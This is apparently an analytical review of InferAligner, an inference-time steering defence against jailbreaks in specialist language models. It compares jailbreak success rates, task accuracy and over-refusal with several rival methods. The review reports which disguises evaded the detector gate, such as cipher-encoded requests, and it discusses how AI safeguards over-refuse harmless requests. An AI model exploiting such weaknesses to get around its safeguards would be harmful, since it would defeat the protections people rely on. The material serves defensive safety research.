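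Wang and colleagues compared InferAligner with five other approaches. Safety data mixing, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all make the model safe through training. DPO makes the better answer in each training pair more likely relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to limit how far the new one drifts. They applied DPO to the finished specialists, using HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

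The other two approaches are safety prompts. Self-Reminder discourages harmful content, while Goal Priority tells the model to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

| Method | Jailbreak success: finance | Medicine | Maths | Accuracy: finance | Medicine | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 48.2% | 21.4% | 42.2% | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| InferAligner | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
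| Safety data mixing | 13.4% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 92.9% | 40.1% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 93.7% | 40.6% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 1.0% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 93.0% | 41.6% | 26.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 34.8% | 25.8% | 37.2% | 92.8% | 43.4% | 38.0% |
| Goal Priority | 25.8% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 39.3% |

On plain requests, the attack success rate with InferAligner was 0% in all three fields. Mixing and the chat route stayed below 1%, DPO ranged from 0% to 4.6%, and the two prompting methods ranged from 7.5% to 29.2%.

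The differences among the safest methods are tiny. InferAligner's 0.2% is one harmful answer out of 500. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge agreed with human labels on about 98% of a 120-answer sample, so a gap of a few answers between InferAligner and the chat route means very little. InferAligner's advantage over mixing on jailbreaks is much larger. Mixing gave 67 harmful answers in finance and 70 in mathematics, while InferAligner gave one and none. However, the test used only ten disguises, so a single disguise that always worked would add 10 percentage points to a method's harmful rate.

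The comparison also somewhat favoured InferAligner, because its harmful examples came from AdvBench, as did every test request, disguised or not. The mixed models learned from harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, and the DPO models learned from HH-RLHF.

### Is there really an alignment tax?

Wang and colleagues call the alignment tax significant. In medicine and mathematics, it is 2.1 to 2.6 points for mixing and the chat route. But small differences can arise by chance, because a model's score depends partly on which questions are in the test.

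MEDQA's English test set has about 1,273 questions, and GSM8K's has 1,319. If two models answer fractions p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly, the standard error of the difference, treating the two results as independent, is:

SE = √[ p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n ]

For mixing in mathematics, p₁ is 0.390, p₂ is 0.367 and n is 1,319, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The standard error for medicine is almost the same. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors, or nearly 4 points here. All four falls for mixing and the chat route are between 1.1 and 1.3 standard errors. DPO's fall of 12.2 points in mathematics is nearly seven standard errors, so it is the only clear loss in the table.

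This doesn't rule out a small loss of task performance. Because the models all answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could detect smaller differences. If one of the mixed and unprotected medical models was right and the other wrong on only 15% of questions, the standard error would shrink to about 1.1 points and the 2.6-point fall would look real. At 30%, the result would still be inconclusive. The four falls aren't independent evidence, because the two in each field share a baseline score, and a lucky baseline would make both look worse. The calculation also leaves out random variation between training runs, which would make small differences even less certain.

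The finance results give no evidence that safety training lowers task performance. The model fine-tuned from a chat model scored 0.8 points higher than the unprotected one, and mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data made no difference to the score.

DPO's drop in mathematics performance may have more to do with this training procedure than with safety. The team took a finished mathematics model and trained it on general conversations, which could easily have weakened its step-by-step reasoning. Including mathematics in that last stage might have prevented much of the drop. In medicine, DPO hardly reduced jailbreaks, so HH-RLHF may have been a poor choice of training data.

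Training also outperforms inference-time methods in some later comparisons. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that Safe-RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, balanced the two best on 1,024 test prompts, ahead of the inference-time methods tested, including the paper's own. Those methods use reward models to guide or choose answers, so the result doesn't apply directly to activation steering, but it is evidence against any general claim that safety training must reduce usefulness more than inference-time methods do.

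### Why did accuracy stay exactly the same?

InferAligner doesn't change the activations when the gate is closed. Wang and colleagues also had the model always choose the most likely next token, so a specialist with a closed gate gives exactly the same answer as it would without InferAligner. Its accuracy could change only if the gate opened on an exam question.

The unchanged scores are still useful evidence that the gate stayed closed for long patient histories, word problems and financial instructions, unless it opened only on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. This was far from obvious beforehand, because the gate was based on harmful commands and general-knowledge questions.

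But exam questions are an easy test of whether a safety method refuses too much. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues call the task data "clearly harmless" to explain why the prompting methods didn't reduce accuracy either. They attribute those methods' small gains to wording that encourages thorough answers, although the largest gain, 1.1 points in medicine, could easily be due to chance.

*NeuroArmor* (2026), which describes another defence with a detector, interprets a similar result more cautiously. Its detector never triggered on academic benchmarks, so the paper concludes from the unchanged scores only that no side effects were observed. It relies more on tests with borderline harmless requests.

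### Harmless requests that look harmful

A pharmacist may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, and a bank's compliance officer may ask how money launderers hide their transactions. A specialist model that refuses such questions is less useful, even with perfect exam scores. Wang and colleagues did not measure this over-refusal.

The gate's perfect score on AdvBench and TruthfulQA prompts doesn't show how it would handle borderline questions, which could fall anywhere between those two groups. Each steered layer has its own gate, so a borderline question might open the gate at some layers and not at others. The preprint suggests using the most accurate gate for every layer, which would at least make the decision consistent across layers.

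A similar warning about InferAligner appears in the slides for *Inference-Time Steering for Safety*, a 2025 tutorial at the ACL language-processing conference. According to the slides, many of the reported results come from the same kind of data as the gate and vectors, and performance gets worse on unfamiliar data and on difficult safe prompts like those in XSTest. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast.

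Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, tested InferAligner on three aligned chat models with seven kinds of jailbreak. They also used XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, to measure how often the models fully answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: before | With InferAligner | Harmless requests answered: before | With InferAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
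| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | 71.9% | 94.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.4% | 65.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.3% | 70.7% | 86.3% | 74.5% |

InferAligner made all three models much safer, but the results fell well short of the near-perfect scores in the original paper. It stopped none of the requests written in cipher on Llama or Qwen, perhaps because the gate didn't classify them as harmful. On Llama, the share of harmless requests that did not get a full answer rose from 5.6% to 19.6%.

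Steering harmed answers to ordinary requests much less. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the steered models' answers won 47.2% to 48.8% of comparisons with the original models' answers, where 50% would mean no difference. This agrees with the unchanged exam scores and suggests that the harm is mostly confined to requests near the boundary.

These were general chat models that already had safety training, so the experiment doesn't repeat Wang and colleagues' work on specialist models. Zhao and colleagues were also testing their own rival method, which they had adjusted using a small set of jailbreaks. It resisted between 85.9% and 91.9% of the jailbreaks. It answered more of the harmless requests than InferAligner did on Llama and Gemma, and slightly fewer on Qwen.

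A developer could make InferAligner's gate less sensitive to reduce over-refusal, but more harmful requests would get through. Gan and colleagues found the same trade-off in CREST, their method for steering across model families. A fixed threshold of 0.2 on its threat scale, which runs from 0 to 1, ruined task performance, while one of 0.8 sacrificed safety. By default, CREST sets the threshold midway between the average scores of its safe and unsafe examples, much as InferAligner does.

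### Would a fixed refusal work just as well?

The preprint's simpler variant returns a prewritten refusal whenever the gate opens, and it should do at least as well as steering on the tests in the main table. The mathematics model gave harmful answers to 211 of the 500 jailbreaks without protection and to none with InferAligner. A closed gate would have left those answers unchanged, so the gate must have opened in at least one layer for each of the 211, and a prewritten refusal would have blocked them all. The exam scores would also have stayed the same as long as the gate remained closed.

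The results therefore provide much more evidence about the gate than about the steering. The gate did impressively well on the jailbreaks, given that its harmful examples were all plain requests. But it may have reacted partly to the disguise. Putting harmless requests into the same ten disguises would test this.

Steering could still be worth having for two reasons. First, as Wang and colleagues argue, the model can explain its refusal or offer something helpful. In one of their examples, a steered InternLM model refuses to explain how to commit insider trading and suggests ways for a company to prevent it. Other steered answers are hardly better than a template. When asked how to break into a government database, the Llama 3 mathematics model replies only that it cannot provide illegal or unethical content.

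The second reason is that steering might do less damage when the gate wrongly flags a harmless question. A steered model might still answer it, whereas a system with a fixed refusal would always refuse. A simple test would be to hold the gate open on harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

*ALIGNBEAM* provides some indirect evidence by comparing its own method with Llama Guard on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard is a separate model that checks requests and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. ALIGNBEAM's method is softer. It blends an aligned model's word choices into the beginning of each answer, and a small judge model picks the safest of three continuations.

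| Method | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | Harmless requests refused (JBB-Benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard on requests | 98.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% |

The softer method refused fewer harmless requests but let through far more harmful ones. InferAligner might show the same pattern, and a developer would then have to decide which mistake matters more.

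### What happened when later methods protected specialists?

ALIGNBEAM can use an aligned model from a different family because it translates between the two models' vocabularies. It raised the refusal rates of three downloadable specialist models on a combination of HarmBench and AdvBench requests, from 34.5% to 88.5% for a medical model, from 28.1% to 91.1% for a financial one and from 11.5% to 76.4% for a mathematics one.

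The blending did much less against WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised requests. A judge model rated 27.1% of the medical model's answers as safe, up from 22.5%, but the financial model's share fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. The paper explains that the blending covers only the first few tokens, so it can miss harm that appears later. InferAligner steers every token and may avoid this weakness, but the weaker results on WildJailbreak are another reason not to rely on AdvBench alone.

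Reported accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in both medicine and mathematics. The mathematics result, a fall from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, is reassuring. The medical result is weak evidence because the model scored 13.1% on multiple-choice questions even before the change, which is worse than guessing. The accuracy tests also used a lighter setting than the safety tests, with one continuation instead of three.

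Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Some of that rise is desirable because XSTest includes harmful requests, but refusals also clearly increased on the two harmless sets in the table above. The paper attributes this to the aligned model's excessive caution, which carries over. InferAligner also draws on an aligned model, but its gate limits when that model's influence applies.

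Intervening on harmless requests can also reduce task performance. When Gan and colleagues tested Nudging, performance tended to drop if the guide model supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens. To address this, they proposed BlendIn, which mixes the two models' token probabilities wherever the main model is uncertain.

Gan and colleagues later found a failure in BlendIn. When the general model Qwen3-8B guided the mathematics specialist Mathstral, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Mathstral often reached the right answer, but Qwen3-8B's guidance kept it writing after it would have stopped, and the scoring program then took a later number as the answer. InferAligner's gate should prevent this on ordinary mathematics problems because it responds to signs of harm rather than uncertainty.

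CREST avoids the problem by steering activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, Mathstral's score on XSTest rose from 92% to 96%, with no measurable loss on GSM8K. A coding specialist wrote insecure code 14% of the time instead of 18%. Gan and colleagues describe this as a 22.2% improvement, but the difference is about 14 cases out of 351 and could be due to chance. The medical model, MedGemma, already refused 99% of unsafe medical requests, so CREST had almost no room to improve it. Gan and colleagues compared CREST's safety with that of Nudging and BlendIn but not InferAligner, so it is unclear whether a translated steering direction works as well as one from the same family.
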